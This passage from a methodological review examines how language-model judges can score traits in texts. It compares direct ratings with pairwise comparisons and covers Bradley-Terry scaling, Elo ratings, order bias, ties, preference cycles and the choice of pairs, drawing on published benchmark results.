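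The benchmark was RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. A judge that scores the answers separately is right if it gives the better answer the higher score, and half right if it gives both the same score. The table shows the accuracy.

| Judge | Most likely rating, with explanation | Most likely rating, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
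| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |

When the researchers used the mean, explanations lowered the scores of the three small models by 7 to 11 points but made little difference for GPT-4o. Across all formats and benchmarks, the mean did better than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 cases. With the mean, judges that scored answers did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases.

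Much of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely rating was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and Llama's in 35%. In those pairs, the mean favored the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, so the decimals contain information. Using the mean could help a trait judge that gives most texts a 3, although Wang and colleagues tested only judgments of answer quality.

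If a commercial model doesn't give users its probabilities, a researcher can approximate them by running the judge many times and averaging the ratings. This should also restore some of the spread lost to reasoning, because each run can produce a different explanation, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. A researcher can also ask for the explanation after the rating, as Nagao and colleagues do, so that the explanation can't narrow the probabilities.

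### Judges that benefit from reasoning

Other studies of answer quality found more benefit from reasoning. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with built-in thinking on and off. The models saw both answers together and picked the better one. Thinking raised the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, by about 10 points on average and roughly doubled the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by less than half as much and took about eight times the computation of the plain prompt.

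Thinking also made this model harder to mislead. When the researchers made the worse answer longer, the model's consistency was 83% with thinking and 74% without. Thinking might also help a trait judge that mistakes length for extraversion. On safety questions, however, a detailed rubric was more accurate than thinking (95% compared with 88%). Safety judgments depend on a policy, such as what counts as a proper refusal, and the rubric supplied that policy.

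*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether judges keep the same verdict when two answers swap places. The judges normally had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. When the researchers removed the explanation, most judges became less consistent. On pairs of similar quality, Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed stable or improved slightly. gpt-oss-120b also became more consistent when the researchers raised its built-in reasoning setting from low to high.

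This test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass it perfectly. But the results fit those of Wang and colleagues better than they first appear to, because explanations also helped the small models in that study when they had to pick one of two answers in a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench, read from its probabilities, was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without. The explanation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.5% to 88.6%.

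Reasoning thus seems to help weaker models most when they compare two texts. Trait studies usually have a judge score one text at a time, and current judges are much stronger than these small models, so reasoning may help less there.

### Overall impressions and verification

Zhu, Jin and Coifman offer a more basic explanation. They argue that signs of a trait are spread throughout a person's language, and that judging them may depend more on tone and feeling than on a sequence of steps like those needed to check a calculation. If this is right, reasoning should help judges verify facts but do little for their ratings of traits.

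At first sight, the results of Jayarao and colleagues support this. With the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised accuracy by 19 points on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover math and code, and by only 1 point on ordinary chat. But this model was already right about chat 95% of the time. The smaller models had more room to improve:

| Qwen 3 model | Chat: thinking off | Chat: thinking on | Reasoning: thinking off | Reasoning: thinking on |
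|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 64.0% | 83.0% | 51.5% | 70.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5% | 93.0% | 65.8% | 86.9% |
| 4 billion | 95.1% | 96.1% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

The smallest model gained 19 points both on judging chat answers, which seems closer to forming an impression, and on checking math and code. The other two models gained more on reasoning questions than on chat, at least partly because their chat scores were already high.

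The results of Wang and colleagues also fit poorly with the idea that reasoning helps by verifying steps. If it did, explanations should have helped most on the math and code questions. When Llama scored answers separately and the researchers used the mean, its accuracy on these questions was 70.2% with an explanation and 81.9% without. Perhaps a brief explanation is too short to check anything and only the longer working of a thinking mode can, in which case the effect depends on the kind of reasoning as well as the kind of task.

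Rating a trait may involve both a general impression and step-by-step reasoning. The cue-based prompt from *Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model* helped with job interviews, where there are particular actions to reason about, but not with life stories. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reasoning effort made no difference in their experiments, which mostly concerned sentiment and toxicity, qualities that readers can often judge from a general impression.

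The interview studies and the life-story pilot can't answer the question because they don't compare the judge with human readers. Most readers of the interview about the sociable week, for example, would probably also have rated the speaker as extraverted.

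## How pairwise comparisons become trait scores

A pairwise judge produces verdicts such as "diary 12 is more extraverted than diary 47", which the researcher must turn into trait scores. Counting wins isn't enough when texts are compared with different texts, because a win against a very extraverted text is stronger evidence of extraversion than a win against a shy one. The Bradley-Terry model takes these differences into account. Its mathematics is the same for any quality, but the experiments with language models mostly concern readability, essays, summaries and scientific prose, not personality.

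### From percentages to positions

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Each text has a position *u* on a single scale, and the chance that the judge picks text A over text B depends only on the gap between them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*_A − *u*_B))

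The Bradley-Terry model places each text on a scale and uses the logistic function to convert the gap between two texts into the probability that the higher one wins. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher text wins, so two texts at the same position each win half the time. Thurstone's older model works the same way but uses a normal curve in place of the logistic function.

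Suppose the judge picks A over B 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is ln 3, or 1.10, above B's. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A's score is 2.20 above C's. The odds that A beats C are then 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, so the scoring model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time.

If A beats C only 60% of the time, that pair implies a gap of 0.41 instead of 2.20, and no set of positions fits all three results. A different curve wouldn't help, because in any model of this family A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C, which here means at least 75% of the time. The results may be inconsistent because the judge is comparing A with B on talkativeness but A with C on assertiveness.

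### Fitting the positions

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the positions that make the observed verdicts most probable. At the best fit, each text's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With 100 comparisons per pair in the example, A has 135 wins, B has 100 and C has 65. The best positions are 0.49, 0 and −0.49:

| Pair | Observed wins | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75 | 62 |
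| B over C | 75 | 62 |
| A over C | 60 | 73 |

The totals match even though every prediction is off by 13. The procedure produces scores whether or not a single scale fits the comparisons, so researchers should also check the predictions against the actual result for each pair.

A text that wins every comparison has no finite score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that all scores are finite if and only if, however the texts are split into two groups, some text in each group beats a text in the other. Researchers often add a prior, an assumption that pulls extreme scores toward the middle.

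Language models can violate this condition by being too consistent. If a judge always picks the more extraverted text, we can learn the order of the texts from its verdicts but not the distances between them. The distances in the scores then come from the prior and the choice of pairs. Asking about the same pair again doesn't help if the model gives the same answer each time.

### Ties

Some prompts let the judge call two texts equal. The simplest way to score a tie is to give each text half a win. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts a tie as two comparisons, one won by each text, which gives a tied pair twice the weight of a decided one.

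Other models predict ties directly. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, the judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two texts is below a threshold. If the threshold makes equal texts tie 20% of the time, a text that scores 1.10 higher than another wins 67% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 18%. A tie is therefore evidence that two texts have similar scores.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that a single threshold for ties fitted people's votes on chatbots poorly, with errors of over 10% for ties. One threshold may not suit traits either. Two diaries can tie because both show moderate extraversion or because neither gives any evidence about it, and only the first kind of tie is evidence that their scores should be close.

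### Why Elo ratings suit chess better than texts

Some chatbot rankings use Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates the scores after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* scales each rating change. Suppose two texts start at 0, *K* is 1 and each text beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 0.50 and B falls to −0.50. The formula now gives A a 73% chance of winning, so A drops 0.73 points when it loses the second comparison. A ends at −0.23 and B at 0.23. If B wins first, the final ratings are reversed. Maximum likelihood gives the two texts equal ratings in either case.

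Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *am-ELO* that each Elo update is a single step toward the maximum likelihood solution, based on one comparison, so the ratings rarely settle. Elo also gives recent results more influence. This makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a diary doesn't change between comparisons. Researchers can shuffle the results many times and average the ratings, as *Elo Uncovered* (2023) does with up to 10,000 orders, but a maximum likelihood fit makes this unnecessary.

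### Using the judge's probabilities

A verdict doesn't show how close the judge came to picking the other text. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) replaces the verdict with the probability that the model assigns to each answer. If the probability for A is 0.70, A gets 0.7 of a win and B gets 0.3. This soft Bradley-Terry model can estimate how far apart texts score even if the judge always picks the same text from a pair, as long as its probabilities are less extreme for close pairs.

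Probabilities carry more information than plain verdicts, but they don't always produce a better ranking. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the soft model, which uses probabilities, with the ordinary one, using eight small open-weight models as judges of news summaries. For six of the eight judges, plain verdicts agreed slightly better with human rankings, by at most 0.03 in rank correlation. When the researchers pooled all eight judges with equal weight, probabilities did better (0.49 compared with 0.47).

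Qian and colleagues explain that one model's probabilities often contradict each other, and that the ordinary model is less sensitive to this because it ignores the size of the probabilities. Pooling averages out some of the contradictions. The differences are small, and many commercial models don't provide the probabilities, so researchers can use plain verdicts with nearly the same results.

### Order bias

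The verdict can also depend on which text comes first in the prompt. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a paper on chatbot answers that contain advertising, reports that eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases on average when the order of the two answers was swapped. The most stable judge was inconsistent in 24% of cases.

The order in which two texts are presented affects some models' verdicts much more than others'. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, order affected 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts, 329 of GPT-4o-mini's and 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's. In 794 of those 908 cases, Haiku chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first.

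*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small models on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict when the order of the two texts was swapped and, among the verdicts that changed, how often it had favored the first text.

| Judge | Readability: kept | Readability: favored first | Essays: kept | Essays: favored first |
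|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 61% | 79% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 97% | 73% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 89% | 78% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 89% | 83% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 99% | 84% | 86% |

Four of the six judges favored the text shown first when comparing readability and the text shown second when comparing essays. A model's order bias can therefore change with the task, so a correction that works for extraversion may be wrong for neuroticism.

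The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and average the probabilities. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, the corrected value is 0.60. If the judge names only a winner and picks a different text after the swap, the comparison counts as a tie.

Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Liusie and colleagues describe a method in which the researcher asks in one order only and adds a constant to the statistical model for the advantage of coming first, like home advantage in sports. If the order is randomized, the first and second texts should show the trait equally on average, so any surplus of wins for the first position reveals the bias. The method assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair.

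A judge that often changes its verdict can still rank texts well, because most changes occur when two texts are close. On readability, GPT-5.4-mini kept 66% of its verdicts in the closest quarter of pairs and 96% in the most distant quarter. Gemma-3-4B changed most of its verdicts, yet its final ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90, while overall consistency correlated at 0.56, which was not statistically significant. A swap test for a trait judge should therefore include pairs that human readers place far apart.

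### Preference cycles

A judge's verdicts form a cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Broad traits could produce cycles even without any random error. In this invented example, a judge picks the text that is ahead on most of three facets of extraversion:

| Text | Gregariousness | Assertiveness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose text A beats text B on gregariousness and energy, B beats text C on gregariousness and assertiveness, and C beats A on assertiveness and energy. Scores on a single scale cannot represent this cycle. Comparing the texts on one facet at a time would remove it.

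It is unclear how common cycles are. Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 0.44 for judgments of how engaging chatbot replies are. That is too high to be the share of triples that form real cycles, because the six replies to each conversation can form cycles in at most 8 of their 20 triples, or 0.40. Choosing at random would give an average of 0.25. Order bias probably inflates the rate. If a judge favors whichever reply comes first, it prefers A to B in one order and B to A in the other, and the formula can then count two cycles in the same triple.

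Brocai and Becker treated changed verdicts as ties and found practically no cycles. They also found many triples in which A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C, up to 29% for Gemma-3-4B. These are compatible with a single scale, since two gaps too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also measures the size of a contradiction, so that when consistency requires a probability above 0.50, a result of 0.49 counts as less serious than a result of 0.

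Correcting for presentation order may remove most apparent cycles. But readability and essay quality may be simpler than extraversion, so researchers should count the remaining cycles separately for each trait.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

A set of *n* texts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 200 texts, that is 19,900 pairs, or 39,800 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. Judging all five domains in separate prompts takes 199,000 calls, whereas scoring each text directly takes 1,000. Designers therefore compare only a sample of the pairs.

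Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models judge pairs that people had already compared in two earlier political science studies, one of them Carlson and Montgomery's:

| Quality | Texts | Pairs | Share of all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration in survey answers | 334 | 6,489 | 11% |
| Negativity of campaign advertisements | 935 | 9,489 | 2% |
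| Grandstanding in congressional hearings | 3,499 | 38,348 | 1% |

Each text appears in about 20 to 40 comparisons. When Licht and colleagues doubled the number of pairs used to score fear of immigration, accuracy and correlations hardly changed. Liusie and colleagues found that with many texts, as few as 2% of the comparisons can give results similar to the full set.

For all texts to share one scale, a chain of comparisons must connect every text to every other. If a researcher compares diaries only with diaries and forum posts only with forum posts, adding 5 points to every diary's score changes none of the model's predictions for those comparisons, so the two groups have no common scale. Each group must also win some comparisons against the other, preferably many. If a diary wins the only comparison between the groups, the best fit moves all diaries infinitely far above the posts.

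A large enough random sample of pairs usually connects all the texts. With 200 texts, the theoretical threshold is about 530 pairs, but a sample of that size leaves, on average, one text with no comparisons. A sample of 2,000 pairs, which gives each text an average of 20 comparisons, makes this very unlikely and requires 4,000 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. A researcher can also arrange the texts in a circle and compare each one with its neighbors and with texts at a few larger fixed distances. This guarantees a connected design in which every text appears equally often.

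Randomly chosen pairs include many that are easy to judge, and these add little information. In the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison of two texts with equal scores is about 25 times as informative as one that the judge decides the same way 99% of the time. But using earlier verdicts to choose close pairs can make scores look more reliable than they are, as Bramley and Wheadon showed for human judges. One of the selection rules by Liusie and colleagues avoids this risk by ignoring which text won each comparison. It considers only which pairs the judge has already compared, and picks the pair whose score gap is most uncertain. Licht and colleagues consider the best way to choose pairs an open question.

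### Shared reference texts

Only the differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Most programs set the average text's score to 0. An extraversion score of 1.0 therefore means that a text is more extraverted than the average text in its study, whether the study is of salespeople or of people with social anxiety.

Scores from two studies can be compared if some texts appear in both. Suppose the same reference diary scores −0.5 in one study and 0.8 in another. A diary with a score of 1.0 is then 1.5 points above the reference in the first study but only 0.2 above it in the second. Researchers need several reference texts because each one's score contains error.

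The unit of the scale also depends on the judge. If one judge prefers text A to text B 75% of the time and a more consistent judge does so 90% of the time, their scores differ by 1.10 on the first judge's scale and 2.20 on the second's. Studies that use different judges therefore need reference texts both high and low in the trait, to match the unit as well as the zero point.

### Writing personas on a scale of rhetorical strength

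Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, applied this idea to how boldly researchers present their work, a quality that resembles a trait. A bold abstract may simply report a strong result, so they separated style from content. They extracted the methods and results from each machine learning paper and had a language model use them to write new abstracts in the styles of 30 personas.

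GPT-4o then compared the personas' abstracts two at a time and picked the one with the stronger, more exaggerated claims. The 30 personas form 435 pairs, and GPT-4o compared each pair on 20 papers, for a total of 8,700 comparisons. The scores ranged from −3.9 for a mid-career academic who had received harsh peer reviews to 3.1 for a persona based on the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. A sleep-deprived PhD student scored 1.0. Given these scores, GPT-4o should pick the student's abstract over the mid-career academic's more than 99% of the time.

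In a second stage, the judge compared the original abstract of each of 8,485 papers with the 30 persona versions of the same paper. This took 254,550 comparisons, whereas comparing all the originals with each other would have taken about 36 million. The researchers used a prior because an abstract that beat all 30 personas would otherwise have an infinite score.

Every abstract is compared with the same 30 personas, whose scores are already fixed, so its score depends only on how many comparisons it wins. The scale therefore has only 31 possible scores, and it ranks abstracts in the same order as counting their wins would. The prior determines the scores of abstracts that won or lost every comparison.

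Two random halves of the panel ranked the texts similarly, with an average correlation of 0.89. In a check with 42 people, the majority agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of 69 comparisons, though only 24 of the 69 involved an original abstract.

Qiu and colleagues don't mention swapping the order of the two abstracts. If the original always came first, an order bias would raise or lower the scores of all the originals by about the same amount. Comparisons among the originals would still be valid, but the finding that two-thirds of the personas write more boldly than the human authors might not be.

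A trait researcher could build a similar panel from diaries that human readers have placed on a scale from very introverted to very extraverted. Comparing 200 new diaries with 15 reference diaries in both orders would take 6,000 calls, and later studies could reuse the panel. Rewriting the same content in different styles would suit traits less well. A diary seems extraverted partly because of the events it describes, such as a party rather than an evening alone, so holding those events constant would remove some of the trait expression the judge is supposed to measure.

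## Experiments comparing pairwise judgments with direct scores

Pairwise comparison takes many more calls than direct scoring, so it is only worth using if it produces better scores. In this invented example, three judges score four diaries directly for extraversion, and each goes wrong in a different way:

| Diary | Human average | Coarse judge | Strict judge | Confused judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
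| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The coarse judge gives diaries 2 and 3 the same score. Comparison adds resolution if the judge can tell them apart when given both together. The strict judge rates every diary one point too low. Comparison removes this error, but so does adding one point to each score. The confused judge puts the diaries in the wrong order. Comparison can correct that only if the judge ranks them more accurately when given both together.

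A judge's strictness has no effect on a rank correlation, so if pairwise comparison raises the rank correlation with human scores, the reason must be finer resolution or better ordering.

### Fear, negativity and grandstanding

Licht and colleagues ran the experiment closest to trait scoring. They used five open-weight models to judge fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Like traits, these are qualities that readers perceive in a text to varying degrees. The prompt for fear excludes dislike, resentment and blame, much as a rubric for neuroticism might exclude rudeness.

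Each model scored the texts from 1 to 9 and compared them in pairs. The criterion was a Bradley-Terry scale built from human comparisons. For the direct scores, the researchers used the model's mean rating, weighted by the probability it gave each rating, instead of its most likely rating. The table shows rank correlations with the criterion for four of the models when the prompt included five worked examples.

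| Judge | Fear: pairwise | Fear: direct | Negativity: pairwise | Negativity: direct | Grandstanding: pairwise | Grandstanding: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

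Direct scores did at least as well as comparisons every time, although the differences for fear are within the margin of error. They did so even though the criterion should favor comparisons, since it also consists of Bradley-Terry scores and comes from the same pairs that the judges compared.

Comparisons did better, however, when the direct score was the number the judge wrote, because those numbers bunched together. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most advertisements a 1 or an 8. Both analyses used the same judges and texts, so the advantage of comparison came from finer resolution, which the judge's probabilities could also provide with less computation.

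This remedy depends on some uncertainty in the judge's ratings. Llama-3.3-70B's ratings had so little that the means stayed bunched together. Its scores still ranked the advertisements well (0.90) but were a poor measure of how far apart they were.

Comparisons sometimes gave more accurate distances than direct scores did. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen-2.5-72B's typical error for grandstanding was 0.19 with comparisons and 0.29 with direct scores. For negativity, direct scores were slightly more accurate (0.17 compared with 0.19). Some of the advantage for grandstanding may arise because the criterion scores were also Bradley-Terry scores, and two sets of such scores tend to have similar distributions.

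Licht and colleagues also checked whether the human scale they used as the criterion was right. They chose 60 pairs of survey answers that Qwen-2.5-72B's direct scores and the human scale ranked in opposite orders, often by a wide margin. Four annotators, including two of the study's authors, compared the answers without knowing which method had produced which ranking. The majority agreed with Qwen's ranking on 41 pairs and with the human scale on one, and 18 pairs had no winner.

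In one pair, the first writer calls illegal immigration a drain on welfare but praises skilled immigrants. The second complains that officials are letting subversive foreigners flood the country. The first answer scored higher for fear on the human scale, but the judge rated the second higher.

The check compares a judge's direct scores with human comparisons rather than the judge's own, so it can't show which format works better for a judge. But it shows that a scale built from thousands of human comparisons can contain obvious mistakes. A judge's true accuracy may therefore be higher than its correlation with such a scale suggests.

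### Ties between direct scores

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how often direct scores tie, which can hide differences between answers. GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores and tied 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 16% for the reference scores that came with the data.

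Direct scores can also bunch together on longer texts. *MaRGen* (2025) describes a system that writes market research reports and has a model score them. The model's direct scores for 20 reports all fell between 6.5 and 8.25 on a ten-point scale, and they correlated only somewhat with its pairwise scores.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare the answers in 7,000 pairs, with the option of calling a tie:

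| | Direct scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, with each tie counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Recovery measures how much the judge improves on random choice when trying to pick the better answer, as a share of the largest possible improvement. At 100%, the judge always picks the answer with the higher reference score.

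Most of the gain came from pairs in which GPT-5 gave both answers the same direct score but could often tell them apart when comparing them. In 3,662 of these tied pairs, the reference favored one answer. The comparisons almost always produced a winner in those pairs, and it was the one the reference favored 78.5% of the time.

The comparisons also ordered pairs more accurately than the direct scores did when the direct scores had not tied. The direct scores were right in 75.2% of those pairs. The comparisons must have been right in more than 81.1% of them, because they were right in 81.1% of all decided pairs but only 78.5% of those in which the direct scores had tied.

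A stricter test on small samples had the opposite result. Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among the four answers to a prompt and then pick the best answer. With GPT-4.1-mini and 100 prompts, recovery was 12% with comparisons and 26% with direct scores. With GPT-5 and 40 prompts, it was 69% with comparisons and 80% with direct scores. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Recovery with GPT-5's direct scores was only 21% in the main benchmark, so these 40 prompts are unlikely to be typical. But the results suggest that success on separate pairs may not carry over to ranking several texts.

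Repeating the direct rating also breaks ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five ratings per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy at picking the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so random variation in the ratings probably broke many of the ties.

### Removing the judge's level

Pairwise comparison also removes a judge's general strictness or leniency. Huang and Zhou (2026) tested how much this matters in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of 232 machine learning conference submissions, scored each from 1 to 10, and compared them in pairs. The researchers turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, then compared both these ratings and the direct scores with the average score from human reviewers.

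The two formats ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 for direct scores and 0.41 for Elo ratings. But the direct scores were 2.1 points too high on average, and 97% of them were between 6 and 8. With 6 as the cutoff for acceptance, only 4% of the papers that the reviewers had scored below 6 were rejected using direct scores, compared with 66% using Elo ratings.

Comparison's apparent advantage disappeared when the researchers moved the cutoff. They repeated the test on all 11,513 submissions with scores and chose a cutoff for each format that rejected 59.5% of papers, the same share as the reviewers. The table shows agreement with the reviewers' accept-or-reject decisions, measured by Cohen's kappa.

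| Cutoff | Direct scores | Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 for both formats | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Adjusted to reject 59.5% | 0.112 | 0.079 |

The direct scores now did better, although agreement in both formats was too low for real decisions. The original advantage of the Elo ratings came partly from rescaling. The researchers stretched the ratings so that the lowest became 1 and the highest became 10, which by itself puts many papers below 6.

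Elo also used more calls, at five per paper on the 232 papers. When the researchers made the same number of calls for direct scores and averaged the results, the rank correlation rose from 0.40 for a single run to 0.48, compared with 0.41 for Elo. Huang and Zhou acknowledge that a maximum likelihood fit might have produced a better ranking from the comparisons. The results also varied by model. GPT-oss-120B did best when it scored five papers in one prompt, a format that provides context without requiring a winner for every pair.

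Removing a judge's overall tendency to score high or low is a weak reason to use comparisons for trait scores. A researcher who has human ratings for some of the texts can use them to correct the direct scores. Without such ratings, comparisons don't help to find a cutoff either, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point.

However, recalibration can't restore the information lost when a judge gives two answers the same score. Landesberg applied an order-preserving correction to the scores of five judges. It raised their overall correlation with the reference by about 23% on average but left recovery practically unchanged, because tied answers stay tied after the correction.

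### Evidence for better ordering

The most consistent results in favor of pairwise comparison come from exam questions. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), six open-weight models judged the difficulty of questions from two American licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. The models estimated each question's difficulty percentile and also picked the harder of two questions. The table shows rank correlations between these judgments and the questions' difficulty for real candidates.

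| Judge | USMLE: direct | USMLE: pairwise | PANCE: direct | PANCE: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Pairwise comparison did better than direct scoring in 11 of 12 cases. Xiong and colleagues suggest that direct ratings are hard because the model has to know how able the candidates are. This explanation works only if the model's idea of a typical candidate shifts from one question to the next, because overestimating all candidates by the same amount wouldn't change its ranking of the questions.

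The two formats also used very different numbers of model calls. Each question appeared in about 40 comparisons, and the model judged every pair in both orders. Because each comparison covers two questions, this comes to about 40 calls per question. Direct scoring used one. Xiong and colleagues also calculated scores from only five comparisons per question, or about five calls, and these did better than the direct scores in 9 of the 12 cases. Averaging five direct ratings might close much of the remaining gap, as it did for Huang and Zhou. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether comparison did better because it ordered the questions better or because its scores had finer resolution and less random error.

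Xiong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Raina and Gales that found a larger gap. GPT-3.5 judged the difficulty of 658 reading questions, and its judgments correlated with their real difficulty at 0.40 when it compared questions and 0.18 when it rated them directly. This suggests direct scoring was especially hard for older models.

A better model can make up for the simpler format of direct scoring. A single direct rating from Claude Opus 5 correlated with difficulty at 0.44 on the USMLE test questions and 0.49 on the PANCE questions. Gemma 4's pairwise comparisons, combined with simple features such as question length, reached 0.43 and 0.45. More comparisons did little to improve a weak model's results. Gemma 3's correlation on the PANCE questions was 0.06 with either five or 40 comparisons per question.

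*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* shows the same limit, though it has no direct scores for comparison. Twelve models compared arguments from online debates on their logic, rhetoric and contribution to resolving a disagreement. The best rank correlation with human scores was 0.48, for Llama-70B. Mistral-22B's correlation was slightly negative, largely because it favored whichever argument came second, and a Bradley-Terry model can't turn such judgments into a useful scale.

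### How comparison can amplify bias

Comparing two texts side by side can also lead a judge to base its choice on the wrong difference. Suppose one diary reads, "Best pizza EVER!!! Ate the whole thing alone on the couch!!!" and another reads, "Nine people came to dinner. We talked until two." A judge that rates each diary separately may take into account that the first writer spent the evening alone, but in a direct comparison it may give more weight to the exclamation marks.

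Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested this with chatbot answers. They used 319 pairs in which the worse answer looked good but did not follow the user's instruction, along with 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs. They also tested a mixed format in which the judge analyzes each answer separately before comparing the two. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human preference.

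| Judge | Misleading pairs: direct | Misleading: pairwise | Misleading: mixed | Ordinary pairs: direct | Ordinary: pairwise | Ordinary: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 54% | 52% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 78% | 62% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% | 52% | 69% | 70% |

Pairwise comparison did worse than direct scoring on the misleading pairs and better on the ordinary ones. Jeong and colleagues explain that a second answer provides useful context when both are equally polished but distracts the judge when one is only superficially better. They read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on misleading pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the worse answer's flaws but still chose it.

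The advantage of comparison on ordinary pairs could have a simpler cause, which is again the resolution of the direct scores. For the misleading pairs, the researchers calculated direct scores from the judge's probabilities, which rarely produces ties. For the ordinary pairs, they used the whole numbers that the judge wrote, and ties probably kept the direct format from getting many of these pairs right.

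The harm from comparison was only two percentage points for GPT-4o, about six of the 319 pairs, and current judges are much stronger. But it is easier to check whether an answer follows an instruction than whether exclamation marks are a sign of extraversion, so comparison could harm a trait judge more than these results suggest. The mixed format is a precaution that takes little extra computation, because the judge can analyze each text once and reuse the analysis in every comparison.

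### Comparing texts that reveal nothing

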